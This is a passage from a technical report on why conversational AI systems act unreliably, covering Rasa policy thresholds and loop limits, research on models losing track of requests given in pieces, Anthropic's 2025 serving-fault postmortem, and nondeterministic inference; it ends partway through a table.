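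In the thread *Rasa_core.processor*, a developer suggested fixing the circuit-breaker warning by making the custom action trigger the wait itself, or by checking the stories and adding more. Another wrote that changing the limit to 20 had worked. That is reasonable if the assistant needed, say, 12 different actions before it listened, but if an assistant never listens, the higher limit only doubles the number of repeats. With that limit, the user in the 2020 log would have received 20 messages over about 45 seconds.

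Repeated actions can do more harm than repeated messages. In *Custom Action is being Triggered Multiple Time Resulting into* (2024), a developer reported that a custom action ran several times for one query before the limit stopped it. If such an action reserved a table, a limit of ten would allow several reservations.

The warning also doesn't identify the cause, and developers on the forum have given different explanations. A reply to Gupta, in *RASA threhold reached*, suggested the assistant had too few stories or used too much history. Stephens blamed long stories and the use of slots as inputs to the policy. In *Circuit breaker tripped. Stopped predicting more actions*, the expected action sometimes didn't run, and sometimes ran but led to several fallback replies.

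A policy can also predict "listen" right after the user's message, which leaves the user without a reply. According to Rasa, an earlier version of the code that combines policies ran the fallback when this happened.

### A loop across several messages

The count of predictions restarts with each user message, so the limit does not stop loops in which the user keeps replying. Rasa's documentation gives an example with a restaurant form, a component that asks for each missing detail until it has them all. The form asks which cuisine the customer wants, and she answers, "Does it matter? I want to be quick." The assistant classifies this as a refusal, but no training story covers a refusal at this point, so it asks for the cuisine again.

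Each round takes about two predictions, one to ask the question and one to listen. Six objections therefore lead to about 12 predictions, but never more than two after any one message. The loop continues until the customer names a cuisine or gives up. The developer can prevent it by adding a story for the refusal, and a monitor could detect it by counting requests for the same detail across the conversation.

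Developers can also train the assistant to change a reply it has been repeating. In another example from the documentation, the assistant gives a standard reply to two off-topic messages in a row, but if a third follows, it explains what it can do. A policy needs at least four turns of history to learn this, because with fewer it cannot reliably tell the third off-topic message from the second.

Rasa's two-stage fallback limits repetition across messages. When the assistant has low confidence in its reading of a message, it asks the user to confirm its best guess. If she says no, it asks her to rephrase, and if its confidence is still low, it asks her to confirm once more. If she says no again, it runs a final fallback, such as a transfer to a member of staff. This procedure wouldn't have helped with the cuisine question, because the assistant had correctly classified the message as a refusal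 but had no story for what to do next.

### What the confidence threshold catches

The assistant runs its fallback when no policy predicts an action with confidence at or above a set threshold. Rasa's documentation gives the default threshold as 0.3 on one page and 0.4 on another.

Whether TED reaches the threshold depends partly on how many actions the assistant has. Suppose one action scores s and the others all score 0. With n actions in total, softmax gives the top action a confidence of

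p = eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

If s is 2, the top action gets e² = 7.39 and each of the others gets 1:

| Number of actions | Confidence | Threshold of 0.3 | Threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | Acts | Acts |
| 16 | 0.33 | Acts | Falls back |
| 20 | 0.28 | Falls back | Falls back |

TED gives the highest score to the same action by the same margin in every row, so only the number of alternatives determines whether the assistant acts. To reach a confidence of 0.3, the top action needs a lead of about 1.35 with 10 actions and about 2.1 with 20. If a developer adds ten actions for a new service, and the old scores don't change after retraining, the assistant may stop carrying out a booking step that it used to get right.

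Lists of this length are common. Masserini and colleagues selected 193 of the more substantial chatbots from their collection, and more than a quarter of these had at least 12 actions. Rasa also adds built-in actions such as "listen". The example in its documentation has four of these, which would turn 12 actions into 16.

A wrong action can still pass the threshold if its score is high enough. Suppose that, out of ten actions, a wrong one scores 4, the right one scores 2 and the others score 0. The wrong action gets a confidence of 0.78 and the right one gets 0.11, so the assistant carries out the wrong one. A threshold of 0.8 would prevent this mistake, but it would also have stopped the restaurant's assistant from checking availability in the earlier example, where the right action had a confidence of 0.686.

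High confidence doesn't show that an action fits the conversation well, because softmax uses only the differences between scores. If one action scores 2 and nine score 0, the top confidence is 0.45. It is also 0.45 if one action scores −8 and nine score −10, although these negative scores mean that none of the actions is similar to the conversation. Rasa offers a training option that keeps the scores of wrong actions low, which it says should help with real conversations. The option is off by default, and softmax still calculates the confidence when the option is on.

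An action predicted from a memorised story can pass the threshold even when the assistant has probably misunderstood the user. In the same 2020 log, the test user's opening message was "doesn't work". The NLU labelled it "Backend tech" with a confidence of 0.39, but a story matched that label, so the memoization policy predicted the next action with a confidence of 1.00. The assistant replied, "Awesome and more awesome". This was a test, and the reply may have been placeholder text, but it shows that low confidence in the label doesn't lower the confidence in the action. Rasa has a separate fallback for messages labelled with low confidence, which would have caught this one at the threshold of 0.7 used in the documentation's example.

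### Warnings about unexpected messages

In 2021, Rasa introduced UnexpecTEDIntentPolicy, which looks for conversations that differ from the training stories. It uses the same architecture as TED but predicts the user's likely next intents instead of the assistant's next action. After each user message, it scores the intent that the NLU recognised. If the score is below a threshold, it predicts a special action called `action_unlikely_intent` with a confidence of 1.00. In the restaurant example, it can do this as soon as the customer objects to the question about cuisine.

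To set the threshold, the policy creates negative examples by taking a random part of a training story and adding a random intent that never follows it in the stories. In one of Rasa's examples, the user and the assistant greet each other, and the user then says that they are in a good mood. A negative example keeps the greetings but has the user say "yes" next, although the assistant hasn't asked a question.

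The trained model scores the negative examples for each intent separately. A setting called tolerance determines what share of these examples may score above the threshold and so trigger no warning. After training, Rasa calculates several possible thresholds for each intent, and the assistant uses the one that matches the tolerance.

The scores in this example are invented. Suppose the ten negative examples for a refusal have scores of −4, −3, −2.5, −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 1 and 2. A customer's message scores 0.5 when she turns down a table that the assistant has offered, which the stories cover, and −1.2 when she objects to the cuisine question, which they don't.

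| Tolerance | Threshold | Turns down a table (0.5) | Objects to the cuisine question (−1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just above 2 | False warning | Correct warning |
| 0.2 | Just above 0 | No warning | Correct warning |
| 0.6 | Just above −2 | No warning | Missed |

The default tolerance is 0, which produces the most warnings. Rasa recommends raising it in steps of 0.05 while reviewing real conversations, until the number of false warnings is acceptable. Each increase also makes the policy miss more of the conversations that the stories don't cover. If the two messages' scores were swapped, no setting in the table would separate them.

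Even a correct warning only means that the message is unusual compared with the training stories. A customer who asks about parking in the middle of a booking may trigger one even if her question is sensible and TED answers it correctly. Rasa's *prioritise labelling with the unexpectedintentpolicy* presents the policy mainly as a way to choose which conversations to review first. The developer can then add stories for the situations the assistant handled badly.

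By default, a warning doesn't change what the assistant does next. TED and the memoization policy ignore it when they make their predictions, according to *Merge pull request #8913 from RasaHQ/intent-ted* (m-vdb, 2021), which added the warning policy to Rasa's code. The form will still ask the customer for a cuisine unless the developer writes a rule for the warning, such as offering a transfer to staff. The warning policy checks only the user's message, so it also gives no warning when the message is ordinary and TED chooses the wrong action.

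## Requests given in pieces: when a model follows its own earlier guess

A Rasa form asks for every missing detail because a developer has listed what it needs, but a general-purpose language model usually has no such list. When a request is incomplete, the model can ask a question, or it can guess the rest and answer. If it guesses, the guess stays in the dialogue history. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models complete a task when the user reveals it one piece at a time.

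### The split-request experiment

The team took 600 complete requests from existing test collections and split each into pieces. The requests cover six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. In an example from the paper's revised version (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), the complete request asks for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. In the split version, the user asks for a 35-minute playlist, then adds Taylor Swift, then Maroon 5, then the 20 minutes for Taylor Swift and finally the 15 minutes for Maroon 5.

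A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has the whole request and reveals at most one piece per turn, choosing the piece that best fits the conversation. Nobody tells the assistant that more information is coming. Whenever a reply contains a full answer, a program scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out, and the best answer counts. The assistant therefore gets several attempts at a split request but only one at a complete request.

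The experiment covered 15 models, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning model o3, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Each model also received the complete request in one message and, as a control, a list of all the pieces in one message. On average, models performed 39% worse when the pieces came in separate messages than when they received the complete request. With the list, they reached 95.1% of their performance on the complete request. The two reasoning models lost about as much as the others when the pieces came separately.

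The tool-calling task is the closest to the agents in this report's other cases. Its scores are the percentage of requests that ended in the right calls:

| Model | Complete request | Pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 98.5 | 98.4 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 89.8 | 91.5 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |

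The list uses the same wording as the pieces, so the wording can't explain the drop. The order of the pieces can't explain it either, because Laban and colleagues ran each list in shuffled order while preparing the requests and discarded any request on which shuffling cut performance by more than a fifth.

In a smaller test with GPT-4o, splitting a request into just two pieces widened the gap between good and bad runs from 19 points to 49, and splitting it into eight widened the gap to 71. But splitting did no harm when the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time for translation. In translation, each new piece only adds to the answer, whereas a new condition in a database query can change the whole query.

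### Lower ability or lower reliability

To separate ability from reliability, the experiment ran each request ten times per model and setting. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which represents a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the requests lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 90th percentile fell from 83 to 71, while the 10th percentile fell from 70 to about 20.

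On tasks that a model either passes or fails, this division depends heavily on the definitions. If a model completes a request in two runs out of ten, the 90th percentile score is normally 100, the same as if it succeeded in all ten. A fall from ten successes to two would count entirely as lost reliability. The small drop in aptitude shows that the models could still complete most of these requests when given them in pieces, but they may not have done so in most runs.

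Lowering the temperature helped much less with split requests than with complete ones. When Laban and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0, its unreliability on complete requests fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points. On split requests it fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and it was still 29.7 when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. A single different token in the first reply can change the user's next message and everything after it. Rounding differences like those Thinking Machines traced to batching could be enough to change that token.

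### An early guess in one conversation

Laban and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a user asks the small Llama model for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The user's first message gives no numbers and no kinds of pastry, but the model answers anyway, inventing four kinds, including a chocolate croissant with 250 calories.

The user then says that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls. The model adds these to its list as a fifth kind and guesses 85 calories each, or 17,000 in total for the rolls. When the user mentions 300 mini blueberry muffins, the model adds them as a sixth kind, at a guessed 120 calories each. The user explains that a mini pastry has about a third of the calories of a normal one, and the model uses this to recalculate the calories for the four pastries it invented.

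The last two messages give 600 calories for a normal cinnamon roll and 450 for a normal muffin. The model correctly works out 200 × 200 = 40,000 for the rolls and then 300 × 150 = 45,000 for the muffins. The right answer is the sum, 85,000, but the model's final answer is 45,000.

That number includes none of the invented pastries, so the first guess did not carry over directly into the answer. It may have done harm indirectly. The first reply set up a list of separate calculations, and the model then updated one entry at a time and never returned to the question about the total. One conversation can't establish that the first reply caused this. A direct test would be to replace that reply with a question, such as "Which pastries did he make?", and run the rest of the conversation again.

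The larger data fit the same account. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first attempted a full answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and models may delay their first attempt more often on problems they would have solved anyway. Answers also got longer as conversations went on. Even among fully correct programs, those from split conversations averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 for those from complete requests, which suggests that material from earlier attempts stayed in. Shorter replies were associated with better results on every task except tool calling, five of the six.

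### Mistaking an action for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) had already given a theoretical reason why a model might hold on to its own guess. It considers models that learn to act by predicting what an expert would do next. The expert often knows something that the record leaves out, so the expert's actions are evidence about it. The model learns to treat actions as such evidence, and then treats its own actions the same way, even though it chose them without knowing what the expert knew.

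In the smallest example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. In the records of the expert's choices, each box is opened half the time and the prize always follows. If a model trained on these records picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. They call this a self-delusion.

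The restaurant's assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose a customer writes, "It's about Friday evening." She is equally likely to want a new booking or a change to an existing one. The assistant learned from staff who could see which kind of request it was. They started a new booking 90% of the time when the customer wanted one and 10% of the time when she wanted a change. These numbers are invented.

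The assistant can't observe the customer's goal, so it gives "start a new booking" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. If it draws that action, conditioning on the action means treating it as evidence, as if a member of staff had chosen it. The probability that the customer wants a new booking then rises to 0.45 / 0.50 = 90%, although she has said nothing more. Intervening means treating the action as something the assistant itself set, which reveals nothing about the goal, so the probability stays at 50%.

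The customer now replies, "I'd rather come at seven." Suppose 20% of customers who want a new booking would write this at that point, and 60% of those who want a change. The two calculations are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

Here θ is the goal, a is the assistant's action, o is the customer's reply, and do(a) marks the action as an intervention. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to sum to 1. The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), which counts the assistant's own action as evidence.

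| Latest event | New booking, if the model conditions | New booking, if it intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| "It's about Friday evening" | 50% | 50% |
| The assistant starts a new booking | 90% | 50% |
| "I'd rather come at seven" | 75% | 25% |
| The assistant continues the new booking | 96% | 25% |

The customer's reply suggests they want a change. An assistant that intervenes would now continue the new booking with 30% probability, but one that conditions would continue it with 70%. If the conditioning assistant continues, it treats the repeated action as further evidence for a new booking, and the customer needs an even clearer message to outweigh that evidence.

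The same effect can make a model repeat itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the data usually picks the best machine. In one run of 20 rounds, a model that conditioned on its own choices picked the same wrong machine 19 times and won five times. In another of its three runs, it settled mainly on a wrong machine. In all three runs with intervention, the model ended up choosing mostly the best machine.

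In the split-request experiment, the hidden goal is the complete request. Someone who writes out a calculation for four pastries normally knows that there are four, so a model trained on such text could treat its own list as if its writer knew the complete request. That would explain why a guess persists. The theory fits only partly, however, because it predicts a small effect when the user's messages make the goal clear, and by the last turn of a split request the user has supplied everything. Ortega and colleagues also derived the effect for idealised models that calculate these probabilities exactly. Commercial chat models do not, and they receive further training beyond predicting text.

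### Training on the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training and having an expert say what the right action would have been, which they call counterfactual teaching. In the booking example, the assistant starts a new booking, and that action goes into its history. An expert who knows that the customer wants a change then names the right action, "look up the existing booking". The training loss depends on how much probability the assistant gave to the expert's action, and the conversation continues from what the assistant actually did. Over many conversations, the assistant learns that its own earlier actions don't indicate what the customer wants. It learns to predict the customer's messages by training on what she actually wrote, which the paper calls factual teaching.

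This remedy requires an expert who knows the goal and can respond to situations that the model creates. Old transcripts of staff at work are not enough, because once the assistant acts differently from the member of staff, the rest of the transcript no longer fits. Switching to another transcript that contains the assistant's action doesn't solve this, because the customer in that transcript may have wanted something else. Adding more transcripts wouldn't help either. Ortega and colleagues left training from recorded data alone as an open problem. They consider the remedy unnecessary when the model can observe everything relevant that the expert knew, or when the user's messages soon reveal it.

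Later training methods address the split-request problem. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) rewards a model for verifiably correct answers and for abstaining. *Found in Conversation* (2026) uses the model as its own teacher. It trains the model's final answer in the split conversation to match how the model behaves when given the complete request, and uses separate examples to train it to hold back in earlier turns. The complete request plays a similar role to the expert's knowledge in Ortega's scheme.

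*Found in Conversation* tested five models and concludes that this kind of failure is "largely closeable". But its simulated user only added information, and never changed its goal, withdrew a detail or talked about something else. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, from Microsoft Research, extends the test to users who revise what they want. For example, when a customer moves her booking from Friday to Saturday, the assistant needs to drop a detail that was correct when she gave it.

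### Is the simulated user to blame?

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation that the models are unreliable. They consider an early guess reasonable, because training rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones. They blame the simulated user more, because it never corrects a wrong assumption. A real person asking about Andrew's pastries would probably have objected to the croissant. Without an objection, the model may take the next piece of information as approval of its last answer.

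Laban and colleagues accept that their simulation is narrow, but expect real conversations to go worse because users may never supply all the details. Missing details could plausibly ruin some conversations, but users could also rescue others by correcting the model, so the 39% drop is not an estimate of how often deployed assistants fail.

Liu and colleagues argue that larger or better-trained models can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks details that the user left out. This is true in the early turns, but the user has supplied all the details by the last turn, and models do nearly as well with the same pieces in one list as with the original request. Missing information can therefore explain why the model makes its first guess, but not why it fails to abandon that guess. The paper also describes a near-constant degradation of about 60% across models in the 2025 results, but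 that figure seems to be the share of performance that the models kept, which averages 61%.

Liu and colleagues propose a second model, called a mediator, that rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction. It follows guidelines drawn from pairs of failed and successful attempts, such as assuming that a user who hasn't explicitly approved an answer is not satisfied with it. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, and report that the drop appears across these models and that the mediator significantly reduces it. This extends the finding beyond the original 15 models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. It doesn't settle the cause of the drop, because the assistant receives only the rewritten instruction, which both clarifies the user's meaning and leaves out the assistant's earlier replies.

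### Shuffling, dropping and replacing turns

Researchers used to worry that dialogue models made too little use of the conversation history. *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) tested transformers and older recurrent networks on four dialogue datasets. The conversations were altered at test time in ten ways, such as removing turns, reordering them or shuffling the words. The models were rarely sensitive to most of these changes. *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) compared models trained on ordered conversations with models trained on shuffled ones. Their average scores differed by at most 2%, and the models trained on shuffled data sometimes did better.

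As with MultiWOZ, such results are ambiguous if the right reply rarely depends on the earlier turns. The split requests don't have this problem because the right answer depends on every piece. They also reveal a different weakness in the newer models, which are highly sensitive to how the same information is arranged in the history.

Models also use some parts of the history more than others. In the summarising task, the user supplied documents in batches, and the model updated its summary after each one. After eight batches, 20% of the citations were to the newest batch and 13% to the first, but only 8% each to the second and third. Laban and colleagues found that all the models underused the middle turns, though the stronger ones usually did so less.

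None of this separates the effect of the model's own replies from the effect of spreading out the user's messages. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) is designed to do that. It holds the user's messages from a completed conversation fixed and examines how much of the later behaviour is due to the model's accumulated replies. It also looks for measurable signs inside the model when changing those replies affects the outcome. In the pastry conversation, this kind of test would keep all six of the user's messages and change the assistant's replies between them.

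### Restating the request or starting again

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating the user's information. In one, every message from the user also repeats all the earlier pieces. In the other, the conversation runs as before, but a final message restates the whole request and gives the model one more attempt. The scores are averages over the programming, database, arithmetic and tool-calling tasks:

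| Setting | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Earlier pieces repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Whole request restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the pieces in every message recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Laban and colleagues give a range of 15–20%, which fits only GPT-4o. Restating the pieces in a final message recovered 44% for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o, but developers can't rely on this in a deployed system because they can't know in advance which message will be the user's last.

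With the final restatement, GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower than with the list alone, and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. The restatement contains everything in the list, and the model keeps credit for any right answer it gave earlier, so the score should have been at least as high if the earlier conversation did no harm. This is indirect evidence that something in that conversation was still interfering, and the model's own wrong answers are the obvious candidate.

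An added instruction told GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. Its programming score rose from 61.3 to 68.0, but its tool-calling score fell from 65.0 to 59.0.

Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation with all the requirements in one message. The list results support this, since the model there received the same pieces without the earlier replies. They also suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said and pasting the result into the new conversation. That is less certain to work, because the lists in the experiment came from checked pieces, whereas a model that has invented four pastries could include them in its summary as facts. The user would have to check the summary before reusing it.

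*MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues, automates part of this by condensing the chat history in the background, which also keeps long conversations from filling the model's context. Any such method has to distinguish what the user asked for from what the assistant assumed. Starting fresh or condensing the history also doesn't undo actions, so if the assistant has already booked a table based on a wrong guess, someone still has to cancel the booking.

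## Anthropic's 2025 serving faults: wrong output from an unchanged model

A deployed language model relies on serving software, which sends each request to a computer, runs the model there and picks tokens from the result. A fault in this software can make an unchanged model give bad replies, even when its weights and the conversation are fine. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that affected Claude, the company's family of language models, in August and September 2025.

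### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Customers can use Claude through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Claude models.

| Fault | Start | Models | Share of requests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | New routing from September 4 |
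| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Not published | Reversal on September 2 |
| Faulty search for likely tokens | August 25 or 26 (the post-mortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published | Reversal on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3, then an exact search |

The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, a context window of one million tokens. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) These servers gave worse replies, though Anthropic didn't explain why in its post-mortem. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to them. The share of requests sent to the wrong servers peaked two days later.

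About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so one user could get poor replies for a whole conversation while another noticed nothing. The fault was much rarer elsewhere, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI. Anthropic had corrected the routing on its own service and Vertex AI by September 16, and on Bedrock by September 18.

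The corrupted output came from a configuration mistake on the TPU servers. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that almost never fits the context. A reply to an English question might have the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. In an agent, the same fault could produce an action unrelated to the conversation so far. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. The test should catch Thai in an English reply, but it would miss a wrong tool name written in English.

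The third fault had a longer history. Claude samples from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. The software has to find these tokens among probabilities spread over many chips. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, and added a workaround. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had moved some steps to 32 bits for speed. As a result, different steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most likely, and the software dropped the top token.

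In August 2025, the engineers corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a fast way to find the most likely tokens. This operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

In the restaurant example, the assistant checked availability with a probability of 63.7% at temperature 1. If the software drops that action and rescales the rest, the assistant passes the booking to staff with a probability of 55.6%, asks a further question with 39.1% and refuses with 5.3%. With greedy decoding, it would then pass the booking to staff every time. The model's scores are correct throughout, so a study of its attention weights or hidden states would explain why checking availability scored highest, but not why the assistant did something else.

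While investigating, the engineers found that an exact search was no longer as slow as before. They switched to it, moved some other operations to 32-bit precision and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Why the faults were hard to find

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first, but none of this caught the faults. One reason the company gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still complete a test task after producing a bad token.

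Faults that affect few requests are also hard to detect in an average score. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of 500 benchmark tasks. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers and all of those fail, the expected score drops to 89.3%, but chance typically moves it by about 1.3 points. If 16% of requests fail, the score drops to about 76%, which is easy to detect if the test requests follow the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic promised to start running evaluations continuously on its true production systems to catch such errors, which suggests that its earlier test requests may not have consistently followed that route.

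Users noticed the faults, but their reports were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. A person using Sonnet 4 on August 30 could have encountered the routing fault, the corrupted output and possibly the top-k bug. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a load-balancing change that seemed routine. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

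The public status log shows how long it took to match complaints to causes. On September 9, Anthropic listed two resolved faults in *Model output quality* (2025) and wrote that it was still monitoring for problems, including those reported with Opus 4.1. The log didn't mention the corrupted output on Opus 4.1, which had ended on August 28, according to the post-mortem.

Besides continuous testing in production, Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep reporting problems.

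OpenAI had a similar problem with its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the model to tokens that fit a required format. The bug made some answers switch language mid-sentence, in one case from English to Korean, and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. To investigate complaints, the Codex team changed its feedback command so engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had run it. It also tested each type of hardware separately and removed some older machines that performed slightly worse. The team found no single large fault that explained the complaints.

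### How a rounding difference changes an action

Even without a bug, rounding can change a server's output for the same request at temperature 0. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the sampling.

Many models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008. Adding 1.0 before the second small number gives 1.0, because both small numbers are lost to rounding.

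The same effect can change an action when two scores are nearly tied. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the score for checking availability is the sum of 2.50 and four contributions of 0.004. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.016, and adding 2.50 gives 2.516, which rounds to 2.52. Adding them to 2.50 one at a time gives 2.504 at each step, which rounds back to 2.50. The score for asking a further question is 2.51 in both cases, so the order of addition determines which action scores higher.

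| Order of addition | Check availability | Ask a further question | Action | Next entry in the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small numbers first | 2.52 | 2.51 | Check availability | A table is free at seven |
| Largest number first | 2.50 | 2.51 | Ask a further question | "The terrace, if it's dry" |

In the first run, the assistant can now offer the table, while in the second it has to deal with a condition that never came up in the first. Because the two histories differ, its later actions may also differ, even if every sum from here on is exact.

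Yuan and colleagues recorded a case of this in which two greedy runs diverged at one token. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so it chose "have".

Researchers ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a set of competition maths problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in a 32-bit format. On a larger set of maths problems, the figure in bfloat16 was 1.04 points, so the first result isn't necessarily typical. They suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and doing the calculations in 32, to get most of the benefit of 32 bits with less memory.

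Yuan and colleagues attributed changes in the order of addition between runs to how the GPU schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines disputed this and showed that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results. But the result for one row changed when the GPU processed it in a batch of 2,048 rows instead of alone. Batch size depends on the server's load, which a user can't see or control, so the load acts as a hidden input. The company's earlier test with the Feynman request supports this account, because the variation disappeared once the calculation no longer depended on batch size.

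For agents, the differences can affect whether a task succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 real software problems. One agent built on Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of them at temperature 0, depending on the run. When the same model was used with a different surrounding program, two runs typically diverged at token 9 at the recommended temperature, and temperature 0 only delayed this to token 32. Some of the variation may also have come from the tools the agents used.

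Two runs at temperature 0 had the same first 93 tokens, but token 94 was "search" in one and "check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked for the relevant code in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the problem. This is only one pair, and the runs could have diverged again later for other reasons. A researcher could measure the effect of that word by starting many runs from each version and comparing their success rates.

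### Reproducible serving and its cost

Thinking Machines solved the problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When attention combines 1,000 positions, for example, standard software may divide them into four blocks of 250 to suit the current workload. The replacement always uses blocks of 256, which gives three full blocks and a last one of 232. The first version took 55 seconds on the company's speed test, and improvements cut that to the 42 seconds reported earlier.

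LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted this approach. The approach can slow responses for everyone who shares a server. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured 931 tokens per second with 11 requests in normal mode, but 415 when one of those requests needed a reproducible answer, which forced all 11 into the slower mode.

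Their own system generates text at normal speed, then recalculates recent tokens in a batch of fixed shape. If a token doesn't match, the system discards everything from that token onwards and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and only requests that need reproducible output go through the check. *CoRun* (2026) avoids changing the calculations at all by padding batches to fixed shapes.

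*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to make output reproducible. Much of the variation arises because serving software chooses a different calculation routine for each batch. Detent keeps the fast routines but fixes the few values that determine which one is used. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the reproducible modes built into the serving programs SGLang and vLLM.

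The same paper measured how much ordinary variation affects answers. A model answered 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, using standard software and greedy decoding. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so it barely reflected those 33 changes. Each problem needed only a single answer, whereas an agent has more opportunities to go wrong because each action affects the next.

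Detent's guarantee holds only for the same model, hardware and settings. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that bfloat16 outputs from different types of GPU first differed, on average, after 65 to 208 tokens, depending on the test. *Vosti* (2026) adds that reproducible calculations aren't enough if the serving software passes them different inputs. The request scheduler and the cache of earlier results must also behave consistently.

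### Replaying the logged request

Before attributing a strange action to the model, an operator can replay the logged input by sending exactly the same tokens to the same model on a server known to work properly, with a fixed batch and reproducible calculations. The log therefore needs the final input, after the surrounding program has added its instructions and shortened the history, along with the model version, the sampling settings and the server that handled the request. For an agent, the replay should use the recorded tool results, because calling the tools again could repeat an action such as booking a table.

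If the restaurant's assistant handed a booking to staff at temperature 0, the replay could point to several causes:

| Result of the replay | Likely cause |
|---|---|
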